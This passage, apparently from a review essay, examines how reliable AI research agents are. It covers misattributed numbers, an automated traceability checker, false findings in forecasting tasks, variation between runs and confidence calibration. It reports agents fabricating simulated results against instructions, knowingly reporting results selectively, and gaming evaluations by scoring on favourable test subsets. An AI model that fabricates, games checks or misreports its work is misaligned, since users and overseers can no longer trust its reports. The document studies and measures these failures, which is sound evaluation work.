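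One of the labelled cases looks like a coincidence. A paper gave 1.57 as a multiplier for the number of operations in a quantum circuit, but the 1.57 in the files was the number of seconds a step took. The agent probably did not copy the multiplier from there. It may have calculated the number without saving it, or made it up. The baseline's 0.9992 is much better evidence of misattribution, because it has four digits and measures the same thing for a competing method. Misattribution clearly happens, but its share of the unsupported numbers is uncertain.

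The six missing numbers do not prove fabrication either. Some came from earlier publications, and the agents may have calculated others while writing the report and not saved the calculations.

The labels are fairly reliable. Two members of the team labelled 48 of the numbers separately and agreed on 45, but only after one of them had revised four labels that broke the written rules. When the same person relabelled 20 earlier numbers, five labels changed, all towards "wrong source", so the original labels may understate the number of errors.

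### Tracing a number to its run

Searching the files for a reported number is therefore a poor test. In the labelled samples, it accepted between 87% and 95% of the unsupported numbers. Alfaqeeh and colleagues built a checker that also compares what the number describes in the paper with what it describes in the files:

1. It extracts each decimal, percentage or number in scientific notation from the paper, along with the surrounding words. For a number in a table, it uses the row label, column heading and caption.
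2. It finds every entry in the result files that rounds to the same number, and sets aside large blocks of raw data.
3. It scores how well the words around the number match the labels on each entry.
4. It repeats the search with up to ten slightly altered versions of the number.
5. It certifies the number only if its best score is at least 0.12 and higher than the score of every altered version.

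The score is

score = shared words / √(all distinct words in either × words around the reported number)

Suppose a sentence has six relevant words, a file entry has five, and they share three. Together they have eight distinct words, so the score is 3/√(8 × 6), or about 0.43.

In one paper, an agent reported a half-chain entropy of 0.8749 bits. Its files contained 0.87487 under the label "half_chain_entropy_bits". This match scored 0.38, no altered number scored as high, and the checker certified the claim. In another paper, an agent reported a result of 0.1000. This value matched 24 entries in the files, but the best match was a configuration setting with a score of 0.11, so the checker did not certify the result.

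The checker certified 85 of the 211 labelled results, and people judged 78 of those (92%) to be traceable. On the papers kept back for the final test, it was right on 27 of 29. The researchers had fixed its rules before labelling any numbers, so this was a fair test. But the checker certified only about 23% of the results in those papers, after correcting for the sampling.

A number that is "not verified" may still be correct. In the final test, an estimated 57% of the numbers that the checker did not certify were traceable. In a paper with 100 results, it would certify about 23 and leave 77. A reader who rejected all 77 would discard about 44 traceable numbers and 33 untraceable ones. The checker misses traceable numbers when a sentence contains several results, when the files use vague labels, or when a table holds many similar values.

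A language model has the opposite trade-off. Claude Opus 5.5, given the same evidence as the annotators, accepted 95% of the traceable numbers but also 19 of the 53 unsupported ones, compared with seven for the checker. On the 129 results not used to tune any method, the model and the checker both accepted 52, of which 51 were traceable. The checker can therefore settle the clearest cases, while the model helps people decide which of the rest to examine first. Neither can establish whether the underlying experiment was sound.

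The researchers then ran the checker on as many submissions as they could and obtained results for 99. On average, it certified 76% of the numbers in GPT-6 Astra's papers, though the sample included only four of these, and 63% in GPT-5.6 Sol's. For the other seven agents, the share was between 8% and 17%. It was only 14% for Claude Opus 5.5, even though that agent met 90% of the official judge's integrity criteria, possibly because the judge used only two or three criteria per paper to check whether numbers could be traced, and so may have examined just the headline results.

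Alfaqeeh and colleagues attribute the gap between agents to how traceable their numbers are, because the checker found about half of the traceable numbers in the labelled samples both for GPT-5.6 Sol and for the other agents combined. But about 40% of the numbers in each sample were ones the checker had certified, whichever agent wrote the paper, and this makes the two rates more similar. To certify 63% of all the numbers in GPT-5.6 Sol's papers with its usual precision, the checker must find well over half of the traceable ones, but across the labelled samples it finds little more than a third.

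Some of the gap is therefore probably due to clearer labels in the files from OpenAI's agents. Clear labels make a result easier for someone else to check, though they do not make it correct.

### Mistake or deception

Comparing a paper with its files can show that they disagree, but not why. An agent could have reported the baseline's 0.9992 as its own score because it read the wrong line, or because it preferred the higher number. The paper and files would look the same in both cases.

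The logs from *MLR-Bench* show that after an experiment failed, the agent produced simulated results and presented them as findings, against its instructions. Chen and colleagues suggest that it had learned to put complete-looking output ahead of correct output. This hypothesis about the effects of training is plausible, but they did not test it. The agent clearly produced the false results on purpose, in the sense that it wrote code to do so, but the logs described in the paper do not establish whether it aimed to mislead anyone.

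Claude Fable 5's "41/41" looks more like a mistake than deception, since the agent relied on the wrong count in its own reviews. Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Opus 5 both corrected errors they found by rereading their own papers, which is also hard to reconcile with a consistent attempt to deceive. But a few runs cannot rule out deception in others.

The direction of the errors would be more informative. If agents were just misreading their files, the wrong numbers should make their methods look worse about as often as better. An excess of flattering errors would suggest a selection effect, but not necessarily an intention to mislead, since agents might check disappointing results more carefully than pleasing ones. Alfaqeeh and colleagues sorted the errors by type but did not count how many were flattering.

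Another useful sign would be an agent that records a failure in its working notes and then reports success. Lee and colleagues looked for behaviours such as weak checking in their audit, and did not try to establish what the agents knew when they wrote their papers. Epoch AI's InnovationEval provides some evidence of this kind on selective reporting. According to Alfaqeeh and colleagues, the logs show that the agents were aware of the selective reporting.

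Developers can reduce errors without deciding whether they were intentional. Alfaqeeh and colleagues recommend that agents insert values into their papers directly from result files, and expect this to remove most misattribution. It should prevent copying mistakes, but it cannot ensure that the surrounding text is right. Claude Opus 4.8 had defined 355 commands for inserting text and values automatically in the paper with the incomplete feature table, but that paper still failed the integrity check, as did the model's other 14.

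## Whether the findings are real and a second run repeats them

An agent can run every experiment it describes, copy every number correctly and still report a finding that arose by chance. In the earlier example of 20 tests of an ineffective drug at the 5% threshold, the chance of at least one false finding is 1 − 0.95^20, or about 64%.

Two rates describe how well a test separates real effects from chance. The false-positive rate is how often the test reports an effect when there is none. The detection rate, or power, is how often it reports an effect when one exists. Both are needed to judge a test, since one that always reported an effect would detect every real effect but have a false-positive rate of 100%.

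Statisticians correct for multiple testing by demanding stronger evidence as the number of tests grows. One common method, the Holm correction, ranks the results from strongest to weakest. With nine tests and a 5% limit, the strongest result needs a p-value of at most 5%/9, or about 0.56%, the next needs at most 5%/8, and so on until one fails. This keeps the chance of even one false positive at 5% or less, but only if the count includes every analysis, even those the agent tried and dropped.

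An agent that chooses its own analyses and decides how much evidence is enough is a kind of statistical test, but nobody knows its error rates in advance. Researchers can measure its false positive rate by giving it data they know contain nothing to find.

### Forecasting returns that nothing predicts

Liu (2026), in *Evaluating Large Language Model Research Agents as Tests of Return Predictability*, tested agents on simulated investment returns. Each agent received 700 months of returns and eight unnamed series that might predict them. It could make up to 40 calls in total to write code and try out models. It then submitted a forecasting model and said whether that model would beat a benchmark, the average of all returns so far. It could also conclude that no model would beat the benchmark. A separate program tested the submitted model on the next 360 months, which the agent never saw.

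In 110 of the 350 samples, none of the eight series had any predictive value. In the rest, one series did, and it explained between 0.25% and 1% of the variation in returns. For comparison, Liu ran a conventional regression test on each series and on the average return over the past year, and applied a Holm correction for the nine tests.

| | Positive verdicts, no signal | Positive verdicts, 1% signal | Mean stated probability | Forecasts that succeeded |
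|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 34% | 74% | 59% | 41% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 16% | 57% | 69% | 48% |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 44% | 84% | 66% | 35% |
| Qwen3-32B | 35% | 44% | 54% | 8% |
| Conventional test | 8% | 56% | | |

The last two columns cover only the forecasts that the agent expected to succeed.

In samples without a signal, all four agents reported a finding more often than the conventional test did, but less often than someone would by trying every series and reporting the best. In 80 of these samples, that approach would have produced a "significant" result 51% of the time, while the agents' rates ranged from 16% to 42%. The agents broke no rule, because the instructions set no threshold and left them to choose their own standard of evidence.

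Opus and Terra also found more of the real signals than the conventional test, but a more lenient test would also have found more. Liu therefore loosened the conventional test until it gave as many false positives as each agent, then compared detection rates. Depending on how Liu matched the false positives, the three commercial agents' detection rates were between 10 percentage points lower and 11 points higher than the loosened test's, and none of these differences was clearly distinguishable from zero. The rate for Qwen3-32B, a much smaller open model, was 26 to 42 points lower.

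This comparison favors the conventional test, because the only real signals were simple linear ones, which that test examines directly. An agent that can build a more complex model would gain little from doing so here. The margins of error are also wide enough to hide a useful advantage, especially for Terra.

Each agent also gave a probability that its forecast would beat the benchmark. For the commercial agents, these probabilities averaged 18 to 31 percentage points higher than the success rate, so these agents were overconfident. Some failures came from real but weak signals that happened to lose over the 360 months, and forecasts that the program couldn't evaluate also counted as failures. In nearly 4,000 runs of the commercial agents without a prescribed threshold, the verdict was positive exactly when the probability was 50% or more, and once the verdict was known, the exact probability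 barely helped to predict which forecasts would succeed.

### What one sentence can change

Liu then added a sentence to the instructions, telling the agents to report success only if they would reject the hypothesis of no predictability at the 5% level, taking into account every model they had tried. The sentence did not specify a test.

| | False positives without the rule | With the rule | Detection without the rule | With the rule |
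|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 34% | 3% | 74% | 45% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 20% | 0% | 59% | 6% |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 41% | 1% | 71% | 15% |

Liu reran Sol and Terra without the rule for this comparison, so their figures differ slightly from those in the first table.

Opus did well under the rule, detecting 45% of the signals, while a conventional test with about the same false-positive rate would have detected 39%. Sol and Terra became more cautious than they needed to be. Sol detected 6% of the signals and Terra 15%, while a conventional test with a false-positive rate of only 1% would have detected about 25%.

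A sentence about earlier research also had a large effect on the agents' verdicts. On 160 samples, Liu gave each commercial agent the same data with three versions of the instructions. One version said prior research indicated a genuine signal, one said forecasting was very unlikely to work, and one said neither. Opus gave a positive verdict in 61% of samples after the optimistic sentence and 32% after the sceptical one. The figures were 59% and 19% for Sol, and 87% and 34% for Terra.

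An analyst should take good evidence from earlier studies into account when reading new data, so some shift is reasonable. But the sentence gave no details of the earlier research, and the optimistic version also raised the number of findings in samples without a signal. If the clinic manager writes that "earlier studies suggest tarovine works", the agent may report a benefit that it would not otherwise have reported from the same data.

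These samples were flawed because Liu had built them by resampling real market data, which repeated some sequences of returns, and some of Terra's models exploited the repeats. When Liu recounted all such runs in the way least favourable to the result, Terra's verdicts still differed by 42 points between the optimistic and sceptical versions.

### When real effects are rare

The chance that a positive verdict is right also depends on how often there is a real effect to find. Suppose an agent investigates 1,000 questions and 100 of them have a real effect, each as strong as the 1% signal in Liu's study.

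Without the rule, Opus would detect 74 of the 100 real effects and report 306 false ones among the other 900 questions. Only 74 of its 380 positive verdicts, about 19%, would be right. With the rule, it would detect 45 real effects and report 27 false ones, so about 62% of its positive verdicts would be right. If half of the questions had a real effect instead of a tenth, 69% would be right without the rule and 94% with it.

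The 62% is uncertain because it depends on a small false-positive rate. Opus gave three false positives in 110 samples, so its true rate could be anywhere from 1% to 8%, allowing for sampling error. At 1%, about 83% of its positive verdicts would be right, and at 8% only 38%. Sol's rare findings may be trustworthy, since it gave no false positives under the rule, but its true rate could still be as high as 3%. At that rate, only 18% of its positive verdicts would be right, because it detects so few real effects.

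The rule would also make Opus miss 55 of the 100 real effects instead of 26. A laboratory that can easily check 380 leads might prefer to work without the rule, but a clinic that will change its prescriptions based on one report should use it.

### Improvements that do not last

Agents that run a long series of experiments judge their own progress as they go. *Open-Endedness Bench* (2026) compares those judgements with the logged results of existing runs. In one task, agents tried to speed up the training of a small language model. Only 16% of the results they judged to be improvements beat the best result so far in that run, yet later experiments built on 91% of them. In another task, on designing computer hardware, 29% of the results judged to be improvements were real ones, but so were 20% of those judged to be failures, so the agents' judgements were a poor guide to which designs were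 better. The figures for the training task are rough because it had only eight runs.

A close fit to the data it already has can mislead an agent in the same way. In *UNSATZ* (Ji, Wang and Sun, 2026), agents buy experiments on a simulated system and try to infer its equations. In one ecology problem, the final model from DeepSeek's agent fitted the purchased experiments with 76% less error than its first attempt, but its predictions were wildly wrong on a hidden test with larger starting populations. Ji and colleagues found that agents tended to prefer revisions that fitted the existing data better over revisions that predicted better.

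Selective reporting makes the problem worse, because the reader doesn't see the attempts that failed. In Epoch AI's InnovationEval, agents try to discover a machine-learning technique that improves on existing methods as much as one in a recent paper they haven't seen. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet? Not yet, but it will claim otherwise*, report that the best attempts achieved 15% of the paper's gain, despite thousands of dollars' worth of computing. Alfaqeeh and colleagues note that some agents knowingly reported their results selectively. This version of the test used only one paper for comparison, so it cannot show how common the behaviour is.

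How often agents report selectively seems to depend on the opportunities they have. In the 135 papers that agents wrote for *Into the Unknown*, the official judge found selective reporting in only 5% of the checks for it. *Automating ML for Science* (Zhong, Li and colleagues, 2026) gave agents the original code and data from scientific benchmarks and found serious gaming of the evaluation in five of 12 tasks. Agents sometimes tested their model on a favourable part of the test data and presented that score as their main result.

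Zhong and colleagues then hid the test data from the agent, had a second agent calculate the final score, and had a third look for misconduct. The auditing agents flagged none in the main experiment, and in a separate check they had caught every known case of cheating from the pilot. The team had also repaired the benchmarks, for instance by clarifying the split between training and test data, so separating the roles may not fully explain why no misconduct was flagged.

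### Letting the agent search and a fixed procedure decide

Qu, Chen and Wang (2026), in *Propose, Don't Judge*, take this separation further. Their agents search for investment factors, rules for ranking shares by how well they are likely to do. Each day, the researchers measure the correlation between a factor's ranking and the returns that follow. Even for a good factor, this correlation averages only 0.02 or 0.03 and swings by much more than that from day to day, so a search through hundreds of factors will turn up many that look good by luck.

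A fixed statistical threshold does not prevent false findings if the agent can keep trying. Suppose it tests useless factors on fresh data, each with a 5% chance of passing, and stops at the first success. There is a 51% chance that one will pass within 14 attempts. Corrections such as Holm's require a fixed list of tests, which doesn't exist when the agent chooses each proposal after seeing the last result. The agent may also submit several near-copies of one factor that passed by chance.

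Qu and colleagues let the agent propose whatever it likes, but a program that it cannot alter makes the decision:

1. The program gives each new factor an imaginary capital of 1 and uses only market data from after the agent submitted it.
2. Before each day's result, it decides what fraction of that capital to bet on a positive correlation.
3. It multiplies the capital by 1 + (fraction × correlation). If it bets half and the correlation is 0.04, the capital grows by 2%.
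4. It accepts the factor once the capital passes a threshold, which takes into account how many factors the agent has submitted.

A useless factor's capital does not grow on average. Ville's inequality limits the chance that it ever reaches 20 to at most 1 in 20, however often anyone checks. An ordinary test at the 5% level gives this protection only to someone who checks once, at a time fixed in advance.

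On ten years of Chinese stock market data, this procedure accepted an average of 11.7 poor factors per trial. Three looser procedures that mimic common practice accepted 37 to 78 when a language model proposed the factors, and 86 to 196 when a simple script did. A better source of factors therefore helped, but did not make up for looser acceptance rules. "Poor" includes factors with a real advantage too small to cover trading costs, so the 11.7 figure does not contradict the statistical guarantee.

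The main drawback is the delay of about 500 trading days before a good factor was approved. The resulting portfolio earned less for its risk than one with no such check. The guarantee also requires that the agent have no information about the later data, but a language model tested on past markets may have some from its training.

Liu tried a simpler version of the same idea by applying a fixed test to the agents' forecasts over the 360 hidden months. The test gave false positives in at most 5% of samples but detected only 25% to 28% of the 1% signals. Opus's own verdict under the one-sentence rule did better on both measures. However, a fixed test's error rates are known in advance, while Opus's could change with a new task or model version.

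### Success once and success every time

An agent may give a different answer when it repeats the same task. Two measures describe this:

- Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds.
- Pass^k is the chance that all k attempts succeed.

If an agent succeeds in c of m recorded runs on a task, then

pass@k = 1 − C(m − c, k) / C(m, k)

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(m, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. An agent that succeeds in six runs out of ten has a pass@2 of 1 − 6/45, or 87%, and a pass^2 of 15/45, or 33%. Evaluators average these figures over all tasks.

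In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran several programming agents ten times on each of 500 software problems. One agent solved 34.4% of the problems on a single try and 52.9% in at least one of five, but only 15.5% in all five. If every problem had been equally hard and every run independent, it would have solved 88% at least once and under 1% every time. The agent therefore nearly always solved some problems and nearly never solved others. A stronger agent solved 63.5% on a single try, 76.2% in at least one of five and 49.1% in all five.

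Pass@k is useful only to someone who can recognise the successful attempt. A programmer can test five versions of a program and keep the one that works. The clinic manager with five conflicting reports on tarovine has no such test, so pass^k is a better guide to how far to trust the one report an agent usually provides.

Bjarnason and colleagues found that runs diverged even when the model was set to always choose its most likely next word. They often diverged within the first few per cent of their text, and these small early differences led to different solutions. The benchmark score varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points depending on which run was used, so an improvement of two or three points from a single run may be noise.

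The variation is easier to see when one task is repeated many times. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026), in *Identical Runs, Different Results*, asked agents to improve a program that predicts late flights, and ran each of six combinations of agent and model 52 times. The typical spread between identical runs was larger than the gap between the best and worst combinations' average scores. Comparing two combinations on three runs each would put the weaker one ahead 28% to 44% of the time.

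Ten of the 312 runs broke the rules on using data, including the seven with the highest scores. Anyone who kept the best result without checking how the agent obtained it would have chosen a rule-breaking run. When Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka excluded those runs, keeping the best of three attempts produced a better program. But on flights from the following year, the programs kept only a third of their improvement. Much of what the agents had found was therefore specific to the year they had worked on.

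### Many analysts with the same data

Two analysts can reach different conclusions from the same dataset without either making a mistake. For example, one may adjust the tarovine results for age, while the other excludes patients who missed a dose. Economists call the variation from such choices "nonstandard error", to distinguish it from the standard error, which measures the variation from having only a sample of patients.

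Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026), in *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, replace the varied human teams of earlier studies of this kind with agents that have different models and personas. They describe the agents' conclusions as systematically different but defensible. Liu notes that Gao and Xiao's *Nonstandard errors in AI agents* (2026) also found that AI analysts with identical data reached different results. *When AI Analysts Disagree* (2026) repeats a well-known study of human researchers, using AI analysts instead. The AI analysts did not converge on a single best method, and they disagreed mostly because of the same choices that divide human researchers.

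Changing an agent's persona can reverse its conclusion. *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (2026) describes agents that received the same data and question but different personas, in political science, public health, psychology and biology. Their findings tended to match their personas' beliefs and often contradicted one another. Forty-two human teams had earlier analyzed one of the datasets, on immigration. The agents reproduced 72% of the gap between the estimates of human researchers with opposing views.

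A person who wants a particular answer could therefore run many agents and keep the analysis that best supports it. The same paper proposes checking for this with the m-value, the probability that a plausible analysis would produce a claim at least as extreme as the reported one. Agents estimate it by running many analyses and recording them all. If six out of 200 reasonable analyses find that tarovine reduces migraine days by at least 30%, the m-value of that claim is 3%. A low m-value is a warning that the claim depends on an unusual choice of method, whereas researchers usually take a low p-value as evidence for an effect.

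The m-value is limited by the range of analyses used to calculate it. If all the agents make the same mistake, such as ignoring patients who dropped out, a claim that depends on that mistake will look typical.

### Ten reports on one question

There is less evidence on repeated runs of source-based agents, partly because these runs are expensive. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (2025) reports 64 runs per question for most agents, but only eight for a deep research model because of the cost.

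Pykälä and Kaski (2026), in *Self-Consistency of Entity Sets and Citations in a Deep Research System*, gave Google's research agent the same open-ended question about cybersecurity ten times. For each pair of reports, they compared the links and the names of organisations, products, techniques and so on. They measured overlap as the number of items in both reports divided by the number of distinct items across the two.

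The median overlap was 0.12 for names and just over 0.01 for links. A typical report contained 162 names and 79 links, so two typical reports would share about 35 names and one or two links. After ten reports, new names were still appearing at an almost constant rate in most categories.

Reports can overlap little without contradicting one another. Pykälä and Kaski counted links as the same only if they led to exactly the same address, and two different pages can support the same claim. They also tested only one product on one question. Reports agreed more on hacking groups and countries, of which there are relatively few, than on security products and techniques. A question about the randomised trials of one drug should therefore produce more consistent reports than a broad question about migraine. Still, a single report is better seen as a sample of what the agent might have found, and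 running the agent again is an easy way to look for omissions.

Evaluators can measure consistency more directly when questions have a known source. *Agentic Systems Need Multi-Run Evaluation* (2026) applies the two pass measures to search, using 739 questions about a company's documentation. For each question, it records whether the system found the right page in at least one of ten runs and whether it did so in all ten. It also compares the answers' meaning separately from their wording, since two reports can phrase the same conclusion differently.

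### Why agreement is weak evidence

Two runs can agree on a wrong answer because they usually share a model, with the same training and tendencies, and often the same data. If the patients who took tarovine happened to have a good month, every analysis of those patients is likely to find a benefit.

Liu ran Opus and Sol three times on some of the samples. Opus reached the same verdict all three times in 80% of the samples without a signal, and Sol did so in 85%. Across those samples and others with a 1% signal, two runs of Opus on the same sample disagreed only 12% of the time.

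By a rough estimate from these figures, a finding is only slightly more likely to be right if a second run of the same agent repeats it. Suppose again that 100 of 1,000 questions have a real effect and that Opus works without the 5% rule. If two runs disagree 12% of the time, both will be positive for about 68 of the 100 questions with a real effect and about 252 of the 900 without one. About 21% of these repeated findings would be right, compared with 19% of findings from a single run.

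Agreement between different agents can be just as uninformative if they have seen one another's work. In *When AI Analysts Disagree*, AI analysts reviewed each other's papers, and some of their results moved closer together. This seems to have happened because the analysts copied example papers, not because they worked out which analysis was better.

New data would help much more than another run on the same data. If the second run of Opus analysed a new group of patients, so that its chance errors were independent of the first run's, about 34% of the findings reported by both runs would be right. Applying the 5% rule as well would raise that share to about 96%, but only 20 of the 100 real effects would pass both tests.

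## Whether stated probabilities match results

A clinic manager who cannot repeat the research on the drug tarovine could still make good use of a report if each finding came with a trustworthy probability. A 60% chance of working might justify trying a cheap, safe drug but not an expensive or risky one. Agents' stated probabilities are often much too high. In Liu's study of investment returns, for instance, the commercial agents' probabilities exceeded their success rates by 18 to 31 percentage points.

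### Calibration error and the Brier score

The usual measure of calibration is the expected calibration error, or ECE. Evaluators sort answers into groups by stated confidence and compare each group's average confidence with the share of its answers that were right. They then average the gaps, giving larger groups more weight:

ECE = Σ (answers in group / all answers) × |share right − average confidence|

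The Brier score needs no groups. It compares each stated probability with the outcome, which is 1 if the answer was right and 0 if it was wrong:

Brier score = average of (stated probability − outcome)²

Zero is the best possible result on both. Suppose a report attaches probabilities to 100 claims:

| Stated probability | Claims | True claims | Share true | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 60 | 42 | 70% | 20 points |
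| 70% | 30 | 18 | 60% | 10 points |
| 50% | 10 | 5 | 50% | None |

The ECE is 0.6 × 0.20 + 0.3 × 0.10 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.15. For the Brier score, a true claim stated at 90% adds (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 and a false one adds 0.9² = 0.81. The three groups add 15, 7.5 and 2.5, for a total of 25. Dividing by the 100 claims gives a score of 0.25. An agent that wrote "50%" beside every claim would get the same Brier score.

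Well-calibrated probabilities are useful only if they also discriminate, meaning that they rank right answers above wrong ones. If the agent had given all 100 claims 65%, the overall share that were true, its ECE would be zero, but the manager would not know which claims to check first. The usual measure of discrimination is AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher stated confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect; the agent in the table scores 0.57.

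With enough past results, someone could correct this agent's probabilities to 70%, 60% and 50%, which would reduce the ECE to zero and the Brier score to 0.223. But stating 65% for every claim would score 0.228, so even after the correction, the agent's ranking of its claims improves the Brier score by only 0.005. *Claim-Level Confidence Calibration for Reliable Decision Making with Large Language Models* (2026) reports the same problem in practice. One simple correction gave a small model a nearly perfect ECE of 0.013 on trivia questions, but its AUROC was 0.495, about what guessing would give.

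ECE also depends on how evaluators group the answers. In a wide group, overconfidence on some answers can cancel underconfidence on others. Some of the studies below use five groups and others use ten, so small differences between their figures mean little.

### What searching does to confidence

The first sign that searching might harm calibration came from BrowseComp, a set of 1,266 questions that Wei and colleagues published in April 2025. The answers are short and easy to check but very hard to find. *The Confidence Dichotomy* (Xuan, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) reports that both BrowseComp and its Chinese counterpart found larger calibration errors in agents with tools than in models without them.

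The Chinese counterpart, *BrowseComp-ZH* (2025), included commercial research products. Grok's research mode answered 13% of the questions correctly and had a calibration error of 39%. Perplexity's answered 23% correctly, with an error of 53%, and Doubao's deep search answered 26%, with an error of 61%. Large calibration errors are likely on questions this hard, because an agent that always states 80% confidence has an error of 5% if it gets 75% of the answers right, but 67% if it gets 13% right.

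In *BrowseConf*, Ou, Li and colleagues (2025) asked two open models to give a confidence score from 0 to 100 with each BrowseComp answer. When DeepSeek-V3.1, the better of the two, gave a score between 90 and 94, it was right only 53% of the time, though this figure could come from as few as 15 answers. The researchers may have encouraged overconfidence by telling the models to assume that every question had an answer and never to reply that they could not find it.

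The scores still ranked the answers well. Almost no answers with a score below 70 were right, while those above 95 were right more than twice as often as the average. Ou and colleagues therefore made the agent start again whenever its score fell below a threshold, up to ten times. This raised the accuracy of the other model, gpt-oss-120b, from 34% on its first attempt to 52%, with fewer than four attempts per question on average. Taking the most common answer from ten attempts gave only 48%. A program can therefore use a score of 92 to choose between answers, even though a person who read it as a 92% chance would be misled.

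Some models that search are much better calibrated than others. In *BrowseComp-Plus* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2025), agents answered 830 of the BrowseComp questions by searching a fixed collection of about 100,000 documents with one of several search engines. Across two of the engines, GPT-4.1's calibration error was 55% to 69%, and GPT-5's was 9% to 14%. GPT-5 was also far more accurate, but accuracy does not fully explain the differences in calibration, because Claude Opus 4 was about as accurate as GPT-4.1 and had a calibration error of only 13% to 22%.

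Calibration also varies among newer models, and the most accurate model may not be the best calibrated. *K-BrowseComp* (Lee, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 300 questions that required searching Korean websites. GPT-5.5 was the most accurate, with 46% of its answers right, but its calibration error was 32%. DeepSeek-V4-Pro got only 30% right but had a calibration error of 18%.

Measuring the effect of search requires testing the same model with and without it. *Look It Up* (Kale, 2025) tested four models from OpenAI and Anthropic this way. The August 2026 version uses 783 questions about facts that predate the models' training cutoffs, so the models may already know the answers. With search, GPT-5's accuracy rose from 76% to 91%, but its expected calibration error also rose, from 0.10 to 0.17. The other three models showed the same pattern, and Kale concludes that search made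 all four systematically overconfident.

The published figures do not support that conclusion, because they contradict one another. If GPT-5 was right 91% of the time, overconfidence alone could produce an ECE of at most 0.09, even if it stated 100% confidence in every answer, but the reported ECE is 0.17. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was right 87% of the time with search but had a Brier score of 0.41, although stating 100% every time would have scored 0.13. The paper's counts of individual questions also imply that GPT-5 got at most 47% right without search, not the reported 76%. The gain in accuracy from searching is plausible, but the effect on calibration needs to be recalculated from the original answers.

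### Search results and error messages

Xuan and colleagues asked whether all tools raise a model's confidence or only some do. They tested a small open model, Qwen2.5-3B, without tools, with instructions to use a tool, and after being trained to use one. The tool was web search for general-knowledge questions and a program that runs code for mathematics problems.

They then took the questions that the model got wrong in all three set-ups and compared its average stated confidence in those wrong answers:

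| Questions | Tool | Without the tool | With instructions | After training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | Search | 88% | 90% | 95% |
| HotpotQA | Search | 86% | 91% | 97% |
| AIME 2024 | Code | 97% | 92% | 87% |
| AIME 2025 | Code | 97% | 90% | 88% |
| MATH-500 | Code | 97% | 91% | 89% |

Search raised the model's confidence in its wrong answers, and running code lowered it. The model that ran code was still far too confident, averaging at least 87% confidence in its wrong answers.

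Xuan and colleagues suggest that the difference comes from the feedback each tool gives. A faulty program often stops with an error message, but a search nearly always returns something, relevant or not. The agent may then treat finding information as evidence that its answer is right, or count the search itself as due diligence.

This explanation is plausible, but the experiment does not rule out others. The model used search only for general knowledge and code only for mathematics, so the subject could explain part of the difference. Its confidence on mathematics also started at 97%, which left little room for an increase. A more direct test would use the same questions and change only the feedback, for instance by warning the agent when none of the search results is relevant.

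### Rewarding accurate confidence

Training that rewards only right answers gives an agent no reason to express doubt, because claiming certainty never lowers its reward. Xuan and colleagues therefore made the reward depend on stated confidence too. Their simplest version gave 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, then subtracted the squared error in the stated confidence. Calibration improved greatly, but on Natural Questions the smallest model's accuracy fell from 43% to 22%. Under this rule a wrong answer with zero confidence carries no penalty, so the agent can do tolerably well by giving up.

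Their preferred version keeps right and wrong answers apart. With q as the stated confidence, from 0 to 1, and a and b as positive weights:

reward for a right answer = 1 + a × (1 − (1 − q)²)

reward for a wrong answer = −b × q²

A right answer now earns at least 1 and a wrong one at most 0, whatever the agent's confidence. If the weights are equal, the agent does best on average by stating its true chance of being right. With both weights at 1, an agent with a 60% chance earns 0.96 on average if it states 60%, but only 0.84 if it states 95%.

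On 1,000 factual questions from a set not used in training, this reward cut the smallest model's ECE from 0.61 to 0.19, while its accuracy rose from 35% to 37%. ECE fell from 0.44 to 0.15 and from 0.29 to 0.11 in two other models. Discrimination improved in all three, so the training did more than lower every stated probability by the same amount. The improvement was smaller on the hard mathematics problems of AIME 2024, where the ECE fell from 0.69 to 0.57.

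The training clearly works for small models that give short answers. The largest model tested had about 7 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training, and Xuan and colleagues do not know whether the effects hold for larger models. They also say their method does not address long reports, because it needs a clear verdict on whether each answer is right.

### Predicting their own success

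An agent can also estimate the chance that a whole piece of work will succeed. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 100 programming tasks, each requiring changes to an existing project. One agent did the task, and a second agent running on the same model estimated the chance of success.

| Model | Tasks solved | Average prediction after the work | AUROC before the work | AUROC after the work |
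|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 73% | 0.62 | 0.58 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 77% | 0.53 | 0.51 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 61% | 0.64 | 0.55 |

The estimates made before the work distinguished successes from failures slightly better for all three models, although the estimating agent had seen only the task and the existing code. With 100 tasks, none of these differences is statistically significant. The early estimates were not necessarily better calibrated; Gemini's, for example, averaged 99%.

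One possible reason is that agents become more confident when a solution looks plausible. In a task on a web browser's dark mode, the early estimate of the chance of success was 45%, because the agent might not know the exact name of a setting. After reading the finished code, the estimating agent raised this to 82%, but the code failed. A research agent that reviews its own fluent draft might make the same mistake, though these tests covered only programming.

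Claude's growing doubt during the work was no more informative. Its average estimate of its chance of success fell from 58% a quarter of the way through to 17% at three-quarters, but it fell slightly more on tasks Claude went on to solve than on tasks it failed.

Kaddour and colleagues also told the estimating agent to look for bugs before giving a probability. This reduced the ECE from 0.42 to 0.30 for GPT and from 0.37 to 0.24 for Claude. GPT's estimates fell by about the same amount for working code as for faulty code, so its better calibration did not help identify faulty code. Claude's fell by 16 points for faulty code and 8 for working code, which would help, but this difference could be due to chance.

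*Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) found the same kind of overconfidence with three different ways of asking agents for their confidence. It recommends using the scores to rank answers, and treating them as probabilities only after correcting them against past results. This advice is sound when scores are clearly higher for successes than for failures, as in *BrowseConf*, but it would help little with Gemini's scores, which barely differed between the two.

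### Forecasting events

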